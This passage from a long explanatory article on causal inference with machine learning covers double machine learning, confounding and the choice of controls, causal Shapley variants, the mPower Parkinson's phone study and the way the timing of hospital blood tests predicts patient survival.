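2. Train a model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and subtract that prediction too.
3. Regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the feature. The slope is the estimated effect.

In the simulation, a customer who uses the product on half of all days and hasn't upgraded recently has an ad spend between 0.45 and 0.495, so a good model predicts about 0.47. If the actual figure is 0.49, the residual (actual minus predicted) is 0.02. If the predicted chance of renewal is 30 per cent and the customer renews, the renewal residual is 0.7. If advertising increased renewals, customers with larger ad spend residuals would also tend to have larger renewal residuals.

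The algebra is short. Write X for the feature, Y for the outcome, Z for the confounders and θ for the effect, and suppose that

Y = θX + g(Z) + U

X = m(Z) + V,

where g and m can be functions of any shape, and U and V are noise that the confounders do not predict. U must also be unrelated to X once one knows Z. The best prediction of Y from Z alone is then θm(Z) + g(Z). Subtracting it from the first equation leaves

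Y − E[Y | Z] = θ(X − m(Z)) + U = θV + U.

The function g has dropped out, and a simple regression recovers θ:

θ̂ = Σ V̂ᵢ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) / Σ V̂ᵢ²,

where Ŷᵢ is the prediction of the outcome from the confounders and V̂ᵢ is the left-over part of the feature for case i.

Chernozhukov and colleagues show that training one flexible model of the outcome and reading the effect from it can give a badly wrong estimate. Machine learning methods introduce some systematic error to make predictions more stable, and the error in g then passes into θ. When the outcome and the feature are predicted separately, the error in θ depends on the product of the two prediction errors, which is much smaller when both are small. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) give another explanation in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*. A model trained only to predict the outcome may drop a confounder that hardly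 improves its predictions, even though that confounder strongly influences the feature. Predicting the feature separately restores that confounder to the analysis.

A model can also memorise the cases it was trained on, which makes the left-over parts too small and makes them depend on the noise. Double machine learning therefore trains the models on one half of the data and computes the left-over parts on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This is called cross-fitting, and it also works with the data split into more than two groups.

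For ad spend, Dillon and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.85, so they found no evidence of an effect. This agrees with the simulation's code, in which ad spend has no effect, but a high p-value doesn't establish that an effect is zero. Usage and upgrades determine ad spend almost completely, so little independent variation in ad spend remains for estimating its effect. By a rough calculation, even if both predictions were perfect, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of a 0.1 rise in ad spend would extend about six percentage points either way. In a real company, a result like this would not rule out that advertising pays.

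### The confounder that nobody recorded

Dillon and colleagues then ran the same procedure on the discount, adjusting for all seven other features. The estimated effect was large and negative, although the true effect is slightly positive.

The formula shows that the estimate is correct only if the left-over part of the feature is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. In this simulation, need accounts for about a third of the variance in discounts, and the recorded features predict need poorly. A calculation from the code suggests that monthly usage, the obvious stand-in, captures only about 8 per cent of the variance in need. Much of the left-over part of the discount therefore still reflects how little the customer needs the product.

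Differences in customers' need hide the true effect of a discount. Ten extra percentage points of discount raise the log-odds of renewal by 0.035. But before any adjustment, customers whose discounts are ten points larger also have a need about 0.65 lower on average, which lowers the log-odds by about 0.8. Adjusting for usage and bug reports removes some of this confounding, but far too little to reveal the discount's effect. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

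If the company can't measure need, it has to find variation in discounts that need did not cause. It could randomise the discounts. Dillon and colleagues also mention partial substitutes, such as emailing a random group of customers to nudge them towards a product feature, or comparing customers just above and just below a fixed cut-off for an offer. In their code, part of every discount is a random draw, so a company that had recorded the draws could compare customers with high and low draws. Need would be the same in both groups on average.

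A model can predict very well even when a confounder is missing, so its accuracy may not reveal the omission. scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* simulates the hourly wages of 10,000 people. A college degree adds 2 to the wage, each year of experience adds 0.2, each unit of a parent's hourly wage adds 1, and each unit of ability adds 5. Ability also makes a degree more likely. A linear regression with all four features recovers these numbers and explains 97.5 per cent of the variance in wages. If ability is left out, the regression still explains 96.8 per cent, but its coefficient for the degree is too high.

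The size of the error follows from the code. Graduates have about 0.19 more ability than non-graduates, which raises their wages by about 1, so the degree appears to add 3 instead of 2. Leaving ability out of the model therefore overstates the degree's effect by half, but lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Accuracy falls so little because ability varies little in this population and parents' wages account for most of the differences in pay.

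### Whether more controls are safer

Before running double machine learning, an analyst has to choose which features to include in Z. Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for features that carry much the same information as the feature of interest, as usage and the last upgrade do for ad spend. They acknowledge that such a feature could be a confounder, which belongs in Z, or a downstream variable, which does not. If it is unclear which it is, they call including it "the safer option" in general, because wrongly including a feature tends to hide or split up a real effect, while wrongly omitting one tends to make a nonexistent effect appear.

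The breakfast example from Martin and Haufe, in which carbohydrates raise the glucose reading but do not influence diabetes, is a good test of this advice. Someone who simply compares patients who ate large and small breakfasts correctly finds the same rate of diabetes in both groups.

Now suppose a cautious analyst also controls for glucose. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate a larger breakfast are less likely to have diabetes. Controlling for glucose therefore creates a very large spurious effect, and double machine learning does not prevent this. With straight-line predictions in both steps, the method would estimate that 60 extra grams lower the probability of diabetes by about 40 percentage points.

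Glucose is downstream of both carbohydrates and diabetes, and a rule against controlling for anything that comes after the feature would have excluded it. Hünermund and colleagues show that even this rule isn't enough. They simulate 1,000 cases with 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1, and let double machine learning choose among the candidates. When the relevant candidates are genuine confounders, the average error is zero. They then replace these with variables that influence nothing but share one hidden cause with the feature and another with the outcome:

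feature ← hidden cause A → control → nothing

outcome ← hidden cause B → control → nothing.

The control is a collider, even if it precedes the feature in time. One such control among the hundred biases the estimate by about 5 per cent, and ten bias it by 12 per cent. The bias is larger when the control is a mediator that shares a hidden cause with the outcome. One such mediator biases the estimate of the direct effect by 13 per cent, and ten bias it by 53 per cent. The method readily selects these variables because they predict the feature well.

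Hünermund and colleagues also reanalysed American survey data on the gender pay gap from 1981 to 2011. Adding marital status to the controls made the estimated gap about 11 per cent larger on average than in an ordinary regression with the original controls. They regard the increase as bias, assuming that unrecorded factors influence both marriage and wages. This assumption is plausible, but the survey data can't confirm it.

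These errors are still small compared with the error from leaving out product need, which gives the discount's estimated effect the wrong sign. When an analyst is unsure about a variable, it is usually reasonable to include it if it precedes both the feature and the outcome, and to lean toward leaving it out if it comes after either of them.

### When a curve of predictions is a causal effect

Sometimes an ordinary predictive model does give the right causal answer, as it did for the economy. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, state the conditions. They start from the partial dependence plot, which sets one feature to the value x in every case, leaves the other features as they are and averages the model's predictions:

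PD(x) = Σ f(x, z) · P(z).

Pearl's adjustment formula for the average outcome after an intervention is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | x, z] · P(z).

The two are the same if f(x, z) equals E[Y | x, z], the true average outcome among cases with those values, and if the other features form a valid adjustment set, which cannot include anything that X affects.

The ad spend example shows that the requirement on f is stricter than it looks. The other seven features form a valid adjustment set for ad spend, so a perfect model's partial dependence plot would be flat. XGBoost's predictions rise with ad spend because the fitted model only approximates the true averages. The test data contain almost no cases with high ad spend and low usage, except customers who have just upgraded, so test accuracy hardly reveals this error. For the discount, even a perfect model would give the wrong curve, because Z does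 not include need.

Sales calls fail the condition about downstream variables because they affect interactions. Changing the number of calls while holding interactions fixed leaves out part of the calls' effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show direct effects on the model's output, and proposes other plots that also let downstream features change. Those plots require a causal model of the features.

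Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution does not influence the other features, such as crime, the number of rooms or the distance to the city, and that these features block all back-door paths. Under those assumptions, prices hardly respond to pollution until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then they drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to residual confounding. In another data set, on the fuel economy of 398 car models, acceleration had a small effect after adjustment, but its direction differed among three algorithms. Comparing several algorithms takes little effort and can show when a curve depends on the fitting method, but they will all be wrong if they lack the same confounder.

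### Forecasts and lists of hypotheses

The renewal model's wrong signs don't matter for the finance department's purposes. Customers with large discounts do leave more often, and correcting the signs would make the revenue forecast less accurate. Predictive importance is the right measure for finding out which features the forecast relies on, for example to decide which records the company must keep up to date.

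The forecast does depend on everyone behaving as before. If the sales staff started giving the same discount to everyone, discounts would no longer be related to need and the old model would be wrong. Zhao and Hastie describe a model of deaths from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

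Importance scores can also suggest what to investigate. Someone who asks why discounts are associated with lost customers will soon hear from the sales staff how they choose who gets a discount, and so learn about product need. Zhao and Hastie recommend using partial dependence plots in this way, followed by a more careful study.

But a list of suggestions can also leave out a major cause. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) simulates an outcome and eight features. One feature, X, has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome and affects it only through another feature, the mediator. A third feature is a close copy of the outcome and is downstream of it. A random forest trained on all eight gives nearly all the importance to the copy and almost none to X. In linear regression and a neural network, X gets a high score only after Vowels removes the copy and the mediator,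 and the result is clear only after a variable downstream of the mediator is removed too.

Vowels suggests starting instead with the mutual information between each feature and the outcome, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This keeps X on the list, but it misses causes that matter only in combination, like the two coins whose match or mismatch decides the outcome. It also keeps every confounded feature, which is often acceptable in a first list because researchers can rule out a false lead in a follow-up study, but they won't examine a cause that was never listed.

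### Building causes into Shapley values

Several groups have tried to build causal knowledge into the attribution. An early attempt, the interventional SHAP values that Janzing and colleagues favour, requires no knowledge of the world outside the model, so it can't correct the renewal model. If entering a larger discount lowers the model's predictions, the discount gets a negative value.

Later variants use a causal diagram of the features. Martin and Haufe compare them on the breakfast example, where a score should give carbohydrates no relevance to diabetes.

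| Variant | Score for carbohydrates | Causal knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values (2020) | a large intake counts against diabetes | how the features influence one another |
| Asymmetric Shapley values (2020), adapted | zero | which features precede which |
| do-Shapley values (2022) | zero | how the features and the outcome influence one another |
| cc-Shapley values (2026) | zero | the same, with no hidden common causes |

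Causal Shapley values are based on what the model would predict if someone set the features to given values in the real world. They fail here because the model uses carbohydrates to correct the glucose reading. Asymmetric Shapley values add features only in an order that puts causes before effects. Martin and Haufe had to replace the model's output with the real outcome to apply this second method to the example, and found that it then treats mediators inconsistently.

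The do-Shapley values measure how changing a feature would change the outcome itself. They give zero to glucose as well, since changing a glucose reading does not change whether someone has diabetes. Zero is correct for a causal task, but it does not help a doctor who wants to know which measurements are informative.

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley values for that second purpose. They keep the usual average over sets of features, but change what each set S contributes:

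E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The intervention applies only to the other features, so glucose keeps its positive score. A second invented example uses glucose, long-term blood sugar and body mass index as features. Ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index look like evidence against diabetes, although it raises the risk in the simulation. The cc-Shapley values give it the expected positive sign.

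The word "causal" in the name could still mislead, because a purely confounded feature can keep a high cc-Shapley value. For example, when S contains no other feature, knowing that the restaurant's street lamp is on raises the expected number of guests from 40 to 56. When S contains the hour, knowing this adds nothing. The lamp's cc-Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 8 guests, even though the lamp doesn't affect how many guests come. The method removes associations that come from conditioning on a collider, but not those that come from a confounder.

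It also requires the whole diagram, including the outcome, and assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones. In the renewal data, product need alone would break that assumption. In a test on 3,000 random linear systems, Martin and Haufe used an algorithm to infer the diagram from the data, which is possible when relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed.

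*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values for a different purpose, to identify which recorded variables are responsible for the confounding. For a treatment that each case either received or did not, the method compares the raw difference in outcomes with the difference after adjusting for all the recorded variables, and divides the gap among those variables. In the restaurant, the raw difference between lamp on and lamp off is 32 guests and the adjusted difference is zero, so the method attributes all 32 to the hour.

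In simulated data with 17 variables, the five true confounders ranked highest. Brockschmidt and colleagues also used records from a randomised HIV trial. The scores were close to zero for the original data, as they should be when treatment is assigned at random, and identified the right variables after the researchers added artificial confounding. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, the scores singled out the severity of patients' illness on arrival, which influences both the decision to use a catheter and the risk of death.

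The method does not need a complete diagram, but its user must name the treatment, include only other variables that precede it, and know that adjusting for all of them is enough to remove confounding. It treats the fully adjusted estimate as the true effect. If ad spend in the renewal data is split into high and low, the method could show how much of its false effect comes from usage and how much from recent upgrades. For the discount, the fully adjusted estimate is wrong, so the method would divide the wrong amount of bias among the recorded features and attribute none of it to need, which is not recorded.

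## Parkinson's disease by phone: medication or time of day?

In the renewal simulation, no adjustment could recover the discount's effect because nobody had recorded how much each customer needed the product. Time of day should be easier to adjust for, since a phone records it automatically. It became a suspected confounder in mPower, an iPhone study of Parkinson's disease that began in March 2015.

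People with Parkinson's disease lose brain cells that produce dopamine, and their movements become slow, stiff or shaky. The standard drugs, such as levodopa, raise dopamine activity and act quickly. *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* (Bot, Suver and colleagues, 2016) reports that 9,520 people agreed to share their data widely in the first six months, and 1,087 of them said they had been diagnosed with Parkinson's. In one task, participants laid the phone flat and used two fingers of the same hand to tap two points on the screen in turn for 20 seconds. The app prompted patients to do this just before taking their medication, afterwards when they felt at their best, and at one other time.

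If patients tapped faster after a dose, medication status would help predict the number of taps. But patients chose when to do each task, and one participant usually did the "before medication" task earlier in the day than the "after medication" task. This person tapped more after medication but also tapped more later in the day, so the improvement could have come from the drug, the body's daily rhythm or the day's routine.

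### Nine diagrams and five tests

Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues (2017), in *On the analysis of personalized medication response*, proposed a way to distinguish the effects of medication and time of day for each patient separately. X is medication status (before or after a dose), T is the time of day and Y is the result of the tapping task. Tapping comes last, so its result can't influence X or T. T could influence X, since a patient who decides to tap in the afternoon will already have taken a noon tablet. X could also influence T, since a patient who decides to wait for the tablet will end up tapping in the afternoon.

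This leaves nine causal diagrams in which X, T or both influence Y. Each implies that certain pairs of variables are independent, either overall or among tasks with the same value of the third variable.

| Diagram | X and T | Y and X | Y and T | Y and X at the same T | Y and T at the same X | What affects tapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T ← X → Y or T → X → Y | linked | linked | linked | linked | independent | medication |
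| X → T → Y or X ← T → Y | linked | linked | linked | independent | linked | time of day |
| X → Y ← T, with an arrow between X and T | linked | linked | linked | linked | linked | both |
| X → Y, T separate | independent | linked | independent | linked | independent | medication |
| T → Y, X separate | independent | independent | linked | independent | linked | time of day |
| X → Y ← T, no arrow between X and T | independent | linked | linked | linked | linked | both |

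The two columns of comparisons at the same T or X are enough to distinguish the three answers. Both come from a single regression,

Y = μ + b·X + c·T + noise,

where b is the difference between "before" and "after" at a given hour, and c is the change per hour at a given medication status. If b differs detectably from zero and c does not, the data point to medication.

In the participant described above, all three variables vary together, which rules out the last three rows of the table but not the first three. An invented patient shows how to use the regression to distinguish among those three. This patient usually takes a tablet around noon and has done 100 tasks.

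| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tablet | 40 tasks | 10 tasks |
| After the tablet | 10 tasks | 40 tasks |

Suppose the tablet adds 20 taps and the hour does nothing, so the patient manages 120 taps before the tablet and 140 after it. The morning average is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 140 = 124, and the afternoon average is 136. If instead the hour adds 20 taps and the tablet does nothing, the patient averages 124 taps before the tablet and 136 after it. Either way, tapping is faster after the tablet and faster in the afternoon. But among afternoon tasks alone, the patient goes from 120 taps before the tablet to 140 after it if the tablet works, and stays at 140 if it doesn't.

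The answer depends on the 20 tasks done at the less usual time. If each of those cells had only two tasks and each of the others had 48, the uncertainty in b and c would be about two and a half times as large as for a patient whose medication status was unrelated to the hour. Such overlap between medication and time of day is probably common. *Daily Patterns in the Timing of Medication and Supplement Intake*, an app study from 2026, found clear peaks in the morning and at bedtime in the times people reported taking their medication.

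The 2017 method handles these patients badly. When the estimates of b and c are too uncertain to distinguish either from zero, but Y is clearly linked to both X and T, the pattern matches none of the nine diagrams. Chaibub Neto and colleagues then use the unadjusted comparisons, which can make both medication and time of day appear to have an effect. As a result, the patients for whom the two effects are hardest to separate may be classified as "both".

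### How many patients responded

The 2017 analysis covered 106 patients who had done at least 15 tapping tasks before medication and 15 after. In simple regressions, 37 per cent of patients showed a possible medication effect and 40 per cent a possible time-of-day effect, and some showed both. In a voice task, which involved saying "aaaah" steadily, 42 per cent showed a possible medication effect and 69 per cent a possible time-of-day effect.

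Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues later sorted 99 patients into separate classes in *Disentangling personalized treatment effects from “time-of-the-day” confounding in mobile health studies* (2022), using the simple regression and two methods that allow for similarity between consecutive results.

| Possible effect on tapping | Average of the three methods | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Medication alone | 18% | 14–21% |
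| Time of day alone | 19% | 14–22% |
| Both | 11% | 7–15% |
| Neither | 52% | 45–61% |

In the later analysis, the simple regression showed a medication effect in 25 per cent of the group and a time-of-day effect in 21 per cent, well below the 2017 figures. This analysis used a slightly smaller group and left out tasks done between midnight and 5 am, so the percentages seem to depend a good deal on such choices.

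The analysis used 41 measurements from each task, including the number of taps, their rhythm and how far the fingers drifted. A patient counted as showing an "effect" if at least one measurement changed detectably, in either direction, after a correction for the number of tests. A patient in the "neither" class may have done too few tasks for an effect to be detected, or the previous dose may still have been working at the time of the "before" task.

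Some evidence suggests that many of the medication effects are real. In the 2017 data, patients who had had the disease longer tended to show stronger evidence of a medication effect, which fits doctors' experience that symptoms become harder to control over time. The evidence for a time-of-day effect was not associated with length of illness. More or better data from the patients who had been ill longer is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because it should have made both kinds of effect easier to detect.

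### What the time of day leaves out

All of this assumes that no unmeasured confounder influences the variables. The hour stands in only for the part of daily rhythms and routines that follows the clock. Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the example of a patient who drinks alcohol at weekends, skips the medication on those days and still does the tapping task. Being sober could then explain the patient's better results on medication, whatever the hour. They consider such coincidences unlikely but can't exclude them, so they call the effects they found "putative".

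Some coincidences seem ordinary, though. A patient who takes each tablet with a meal will always do the "after" task on a fuller stomach, whatever time the meal is. Someone who is exhausted one day may forget a dose and also tap slowly. Patients were also told to do the "after" task when they felt at their best, so they could have done better in it even if the drug had no effect. Comparing tasks done at the same hour doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

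Patients also get faster at tapping with practice over the months, so a patient who did mostly "before" tasks at first and mostly "after" tasks later would appear to benefit from the drug. The researchers therefore subtracted a smooth trend from each patient's results. That trend can't capture a warm-up within the day, which could still look like a drug effect because the "after" task always comes second when a patient does both tasks around the same dose.

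The test also assumes that effects stay constant over the study and that different influences don't cancel out exactly, since that would look like independence. The regression also fits a straight line to the hour, which causes the same problem as it would with the bike rentals. If a patient taps fastest at midday, the regression could attribute some of that speed to a mid-morning tablet.

### Randomising within one person

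Before the diagram test, Chaibub Neto, Prentice and colleagues (2016), in *Towards personalized causal inference of medication response in mobile health*, had suggested an experiment. The phone tosses a coin before each task and asks the patient to do it either before or after medication. Patients won't always comply, so the analysis compares tasks by what the phone requested, and then corrects for compliance:

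effect of medication = difference in average taps between the two requests ÷ difference in the share of tasks done after medication.

If 80 per cent of tasks come after medication when the phone asks for them after, and 20 per cent do when it asks for them before, the second difference is 0.6. A difference of 12 taps would imply an effect of 12 / 0.6 = 20 taps. The coin is an instrumental variable, meaning a source of variation in the treatment that is unrelated to the confounders and influences the outcome only through the treatment. In simulated data with hidden confounders, this method kept false positives at the intended rate, while ordinary comparisons of medicated and unmedicated tasks produced far too many.

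Tossing a coin to decide whether a patient is asked to do the tapping task before or after medication doesn't remove the effect of time of day. If the patient takes a tablet at noon, a "before" task is also a morning task, so the coin toss influences tapping through the hour as well as the drug. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that in a walking test, a patient might wear pyjamas in the morning and tight trousers in the afternoon, which would change the readings from the phone in their pocket. They suggest requesting both "before" and "after" tasks within a narrow window around the dose, though the window has to be long enough for the drug to start working.

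Randomising only the time of the task would stop patients from choosing when they feel best. It wouldn't separate the drug from the hour if they always took the tablet at noon, because a task at 11 am would always come before the tablet and one at 3 pm after it. A better design would keep the task at 1 pm and, with a doctor's approval, randomise whether the patient takes the tablet at noon or just after the task. The hour would then be the same in both conditions, and tiredness, clothing and alcohol would balance out over many days. Lunch would also have to stay at a fixed time. Patients might still try harder or feel better because they knew they had taken the drug, unless they received identical-looking capsules at both times, with only one containing the drug.

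This would be an N-of-1 trial, in which a single patient switches between treatments many times in random order. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026) explain in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* that repetition makes an individual's response measurable, since someone who seems to respond the first time often doesn't the second time. Such trials suit treatments that start working and wear off quickly, with no effect carrying over into the next period. A single dose of a fast-acting Parkinson's drug may come close to this. The design is still uncommon in medicine, which *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* attributes to its complexity, its statistical difficulties and doctors' unfamiliarity with it.

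Random order also helps prevent a chance pattern in the results from looking like an effect of medication. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 60 results that zigzagged around a constant average, with no effect of medication or hour. Labelling them alternately "before" and "after" gave a p-value of about 0.00000002, because the labels happened to alternate in step with the results. Randomly ordering the labels gave a p-value of 0.99 for the same results.

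*Improving Prediction of Falls and Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson Disease*, a 2025 protocol, describes a study in which patients are asked to do movement tasks on a newer version of the app at about the same time each day, while their medication is working. This makes it easier to follow the disease over the years, but without unmedicated tasks for comparison, the data can't be used to measure the drug's effect.

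### Disease, age or identity

The same research group also asked whether a model that separates patients from healthy people detects the disease or something else, such as who each person is. In 2017 the group took 100 tasks from each of ten patients and ten healthy people, and split each person's tasks between the training and test data. A random forest separated the patients from the healthy people, but it separated arbitrary groups of the same twenty people just as well, so it had mostly learned to recognise individuals. Keeping all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set prevents this.

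Age and sex are harder to rule out. The healthy volunteers in mPower were mostly younger than the patients, and age also changes how people walk. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) measured this confounding by shuffling the labels "patient" and "healthy" only among people of the same sex and age group, then retraining the model. Unlike permutation importance, this method, called restricted permutation, shuffles the outcome rather than the features.

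For example, suppose that eight of ten older people have the disease and two of ten younger people do. A model that calls every older person a patient and every younger person healthy is right 80 per cent of the time. Shuffling the labels within each age group still leaves eight older people labelled as patients, so the model's accuracy stays at 80 per cent. Within each age group, the shuffled labels are unrelated to who is ill, so any remaining accuracy above guessing seems to come from age.

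With the mPower walking data, the models scored above 0.81. The score is the chance that a model rates a random patient as more likely to be ill than a random healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With shuffled labels, the models still scored about 0.7. From the difference, the researchers estimated that the score would be about 0.66 without the help of age and sex. When they matched patients with healthy people of similar age and sex, the score with shuffled labels fell to about 0.5, as it should.

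A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that the shuffled score can overstate how much a model relies on age. Suppose that, among the same twenty people, age has no influence on walking and the model recognises the disease perfectly. After shuffling, an older patient has an 80 per cent chance of the label "patient", and an older healthy person has a 20 per cent chance of the label "healthy". The model's predictions therefore match the shuffled labels for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the older people on average, and the same holds for the younger people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the score is well above chance even though the model has learned nothing from age.

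The algebra gives the same result for linear relationships. Let a be the effect of age on gait, g the effect of age on disease and d the effect of disease on gait, with all variables on a standard scale. The confounded part of the association between disease and gait is a·g, but the association that remains after shuffling averages

a·g + d·g².

Older people walk differently partly because they have the disease more often, and this produces the extra term. It disappears only if the disease has no effect on gait or age has no effect on the disease. In mPower, the shuffled score of 0.7 therefore probably overstates the influence of age and sex, and the models may detect the disease better than 0.66 suggests.

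The 2019 paper replaces shuffling with tests of independence among the model's score, the diagnosis and age, like those for medication and time of day. If matching has worked, for instance, age and diagnosis should be independent in the matched sample. These tests show whether an adjustment has worked, but not how much of a model's accuracy comes from age.

In data from 3,944 people, matching people by age passed. Weighting people to balance the ages passed a test for steadily rising or falling relationships but failed a more general test. A third adjustment, which subtracts from each feature the value predicted by a straight-line fit on age, failed outright. After this adjustment, the model scored higher than before, and the four least important features became the four most important.

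The reason is easiest to see in a feature that can only be 0 or 1. If the regression line predicts 0.20 at age 40 and 0.30 at age 60, subtracting the prediction turns a 0 into −0.20 for the younger person and −0.30 for the older one. The original feature was only weakly related to age, but age can be worked out exactly from the "corrected" value, and a random forest can use that information. *Confound-leakage* describes the same risk in a model that diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from speech. The model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after the same kind of correction for age, sex, education and depression.

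## Hospital blood tests: the hour of the test and the patient's survival

Hospital staff choose when to take a patient's blood, just as mPower participants chose when to tap on their phones, and the staff's choice depends partly on how ill the patient seems. The hour of a blood test can therefore predict whether the patient survives, even if it has no effect on anyone's health. Time of day was the suspected confounder in the bike rental and Parkinson's data, but here it is the feature, and the severity of the illness is the confounder (hour of the test ← severity → survival).

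Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the timing and the results of blood tests and other laboratory tests predicted survival. They studied 272 kinds of test in the records of 669,452 patients who had visited two large Boston hospitals in the year starting July 2005. They counted patients as survivors if the records listed them as alive three years after that year ended.

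For each kind of test, they

1. picked one test at random from each patient's year, and looked up the previous test of the same kind if there was one;
2. predicted survival from the patient's age, sex and race alone;
3. added the result, meaning the measured value and any "high" or "low" flag from the laboratory;
4. added the timing instead, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test;
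5. added both.

For 233 of the 272 kinds of test, patients who had the test differed in survival from patients of the same age, sex and race who did not. The tested patients did worse for 211 of these kinds and better for the other 22, including cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

For 210 kinds of test, Agniel and colleagues could fit models that also used the previous test. For 36 of these, neither the timing nor the result improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68 per cent) of the remaining 174. It also predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days better for 56 of 70.

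The 68 per cent figure depends heavily on the time between tests. The next table shows how often each variable was the best single addition to age, sex and race.

| Best single addition | Using one test (248 kinds) | Using two tests in a row (210 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value | 106 | 56 |
| Hour of the day | 104 | 47 |
| Time since the previous test | not available | 76 |
| "High" or "low" flag | 20 | 12 |
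| Day of the week | 14 | 7 |
| None | 4 | 12 |

When only one test was available, the hour of the test was the best predictor of survival about as often as the measured value, even though the hour contains no measurement of the patient's body. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept the models simple, and the hour would probably add less to a model that included the patient's diagnoses and drugs.

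### A normal result at 4 am

The timing of a white blood cell count can predict survival better than the result. The count can rise with an infection and fall during cancer treatment, and an abnormal result does predict lower survival. Of the patients with a normal count, 94.3 per cent were alive three years later, compared with 86.7 per cent of those with a low count and 87.9 per cent of those with a high one. But patients with a normal count at an unusual time often did no better than patients with an abnormal count at an ordinary time, and sometimes did much worse.

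| Normal count, unusual timing | Abnormal count, ordinary timing |
|---|---|
| 4 am: 85.4% survived | 4 pm: 93.0% (low count), 91.4% (high count) |
| Sunday: 87.8% | Wednesday: 87.4% (low), 88.8% (high) |
| Less than a day after the last test: 78.9% | At least a year after the last test: 97.4% (low), 95.3% (high) |

A blood test at 4 am usually means that the patient is already in the hospital or that something has worried the staff. Agniel and colleagues found that separating inpatients from other patients explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival. The rest may reflect things a doctor noticed at the bedside but didn't record, such as the patient's colour or breathing.

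A hypothetical hospital tests 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 are severely ill and have a 70 per cent chance of surviving, while the other 900 have a 98 per cent chance. Doctors test 50 of the severely ill patients and 50 of the others at night.

| | Severely ill | Others | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at night | 50 | 50 | (35 + 49) / 100 = 84% |
| Tested by day | 50 | 850 | (35 + 833) / 900 ≈ 96% |

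If the hospital now moves every blood draw to noon, the same 100 patients are still severely ill, and 48 of the 1,000 can still be expected to die. In a real hospital, the move could even increase deaths, because a night test sometimes reveals a problem that cannot wait until noon. A naive reading of the model would suggest the opposite, that the move reduces deaths.

The hour of a test is still useful for forecasting survival. If two patients have the same white cell count but only one was tested at 4 am, an insurer or a hospital planning its beds should expect that patient to do worse. Agniel and colleagues also suggest using timing when results are missing. Insurance claims, for instance, may list tests without their results, but a test that doctors repeated quickly was probably abnormal. A warning based on the hour is less useful to the doctor who ordered the night test, because that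 doctor was already worried.

### Intensive care reverses the pattern

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Healthcare processes of laboratory tests for the prediction of mortality*, studied 12 blood tests during the first 24 hours after admission in about 52,000 adults in intensive care at another Boston hospital, 12.3 per cent of whom died there. Adding the hour of the test, the number of tests and the time since admission improved the prediction of death for nine of the 12 tests. The gain was largest for glucose, where the score rose from 0.555 to 0.630 (0.5 is guessing, as with the mPower models). The score for albumin, a blood protein, hardly changed. The models included no other measure of how ill the patients were, so timing may have tracked severity that a fuller record would show.

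For most of the tests, though, including the white cell count, patients tested between midnight and 6 am had the lowest mortality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that close monitoring at night may catch dangerous changes in time. A simpler explanation is that night tests in intensive care are usually routine. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, explain that hospital staff routinely take blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds three or four hours later. If nearly every intensive care patient has a test at 5 am, a test at that hour is little evidence that staff are worried about the patient, and an extra test in the evening is stronger evidence. This would fit the white cell counts, where mortality was highest for tests between 6 pm and midnight.

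The number of tests can be misread in a similar way. Mortality was lowest among patients with six to ten glucose tests in the first day and highest among those with none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that doctors should not delay or omit such tests, but concede that their data cannot support a causal statement. They also mention that the pattern could arise because doctors stop treating patients who have very little chance of survival. Such patients would have few tests and die soon afterwards, and more testing would not have saved them.

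### A glucose rhythm made partly by sampling

The choice of when to test can also distort the results. *Circadian rhythm of blood glucose values in critically ill patients* (Egi, Bellomo and colleagues, 2007) analysed 208,362 glucose readings from 8,307 patients in four hospitals. The average reading varied over the day by 0.22 to 0.28 mmol/L in three hospitals and by 0.95 mmol/L in the fourth. In all four, readings between 5:30 and 6:30 am were lower than the daily average. Egi and colleagues took this for a circadian rhythm, a daily cycle in the patients' control of their blood glucose.

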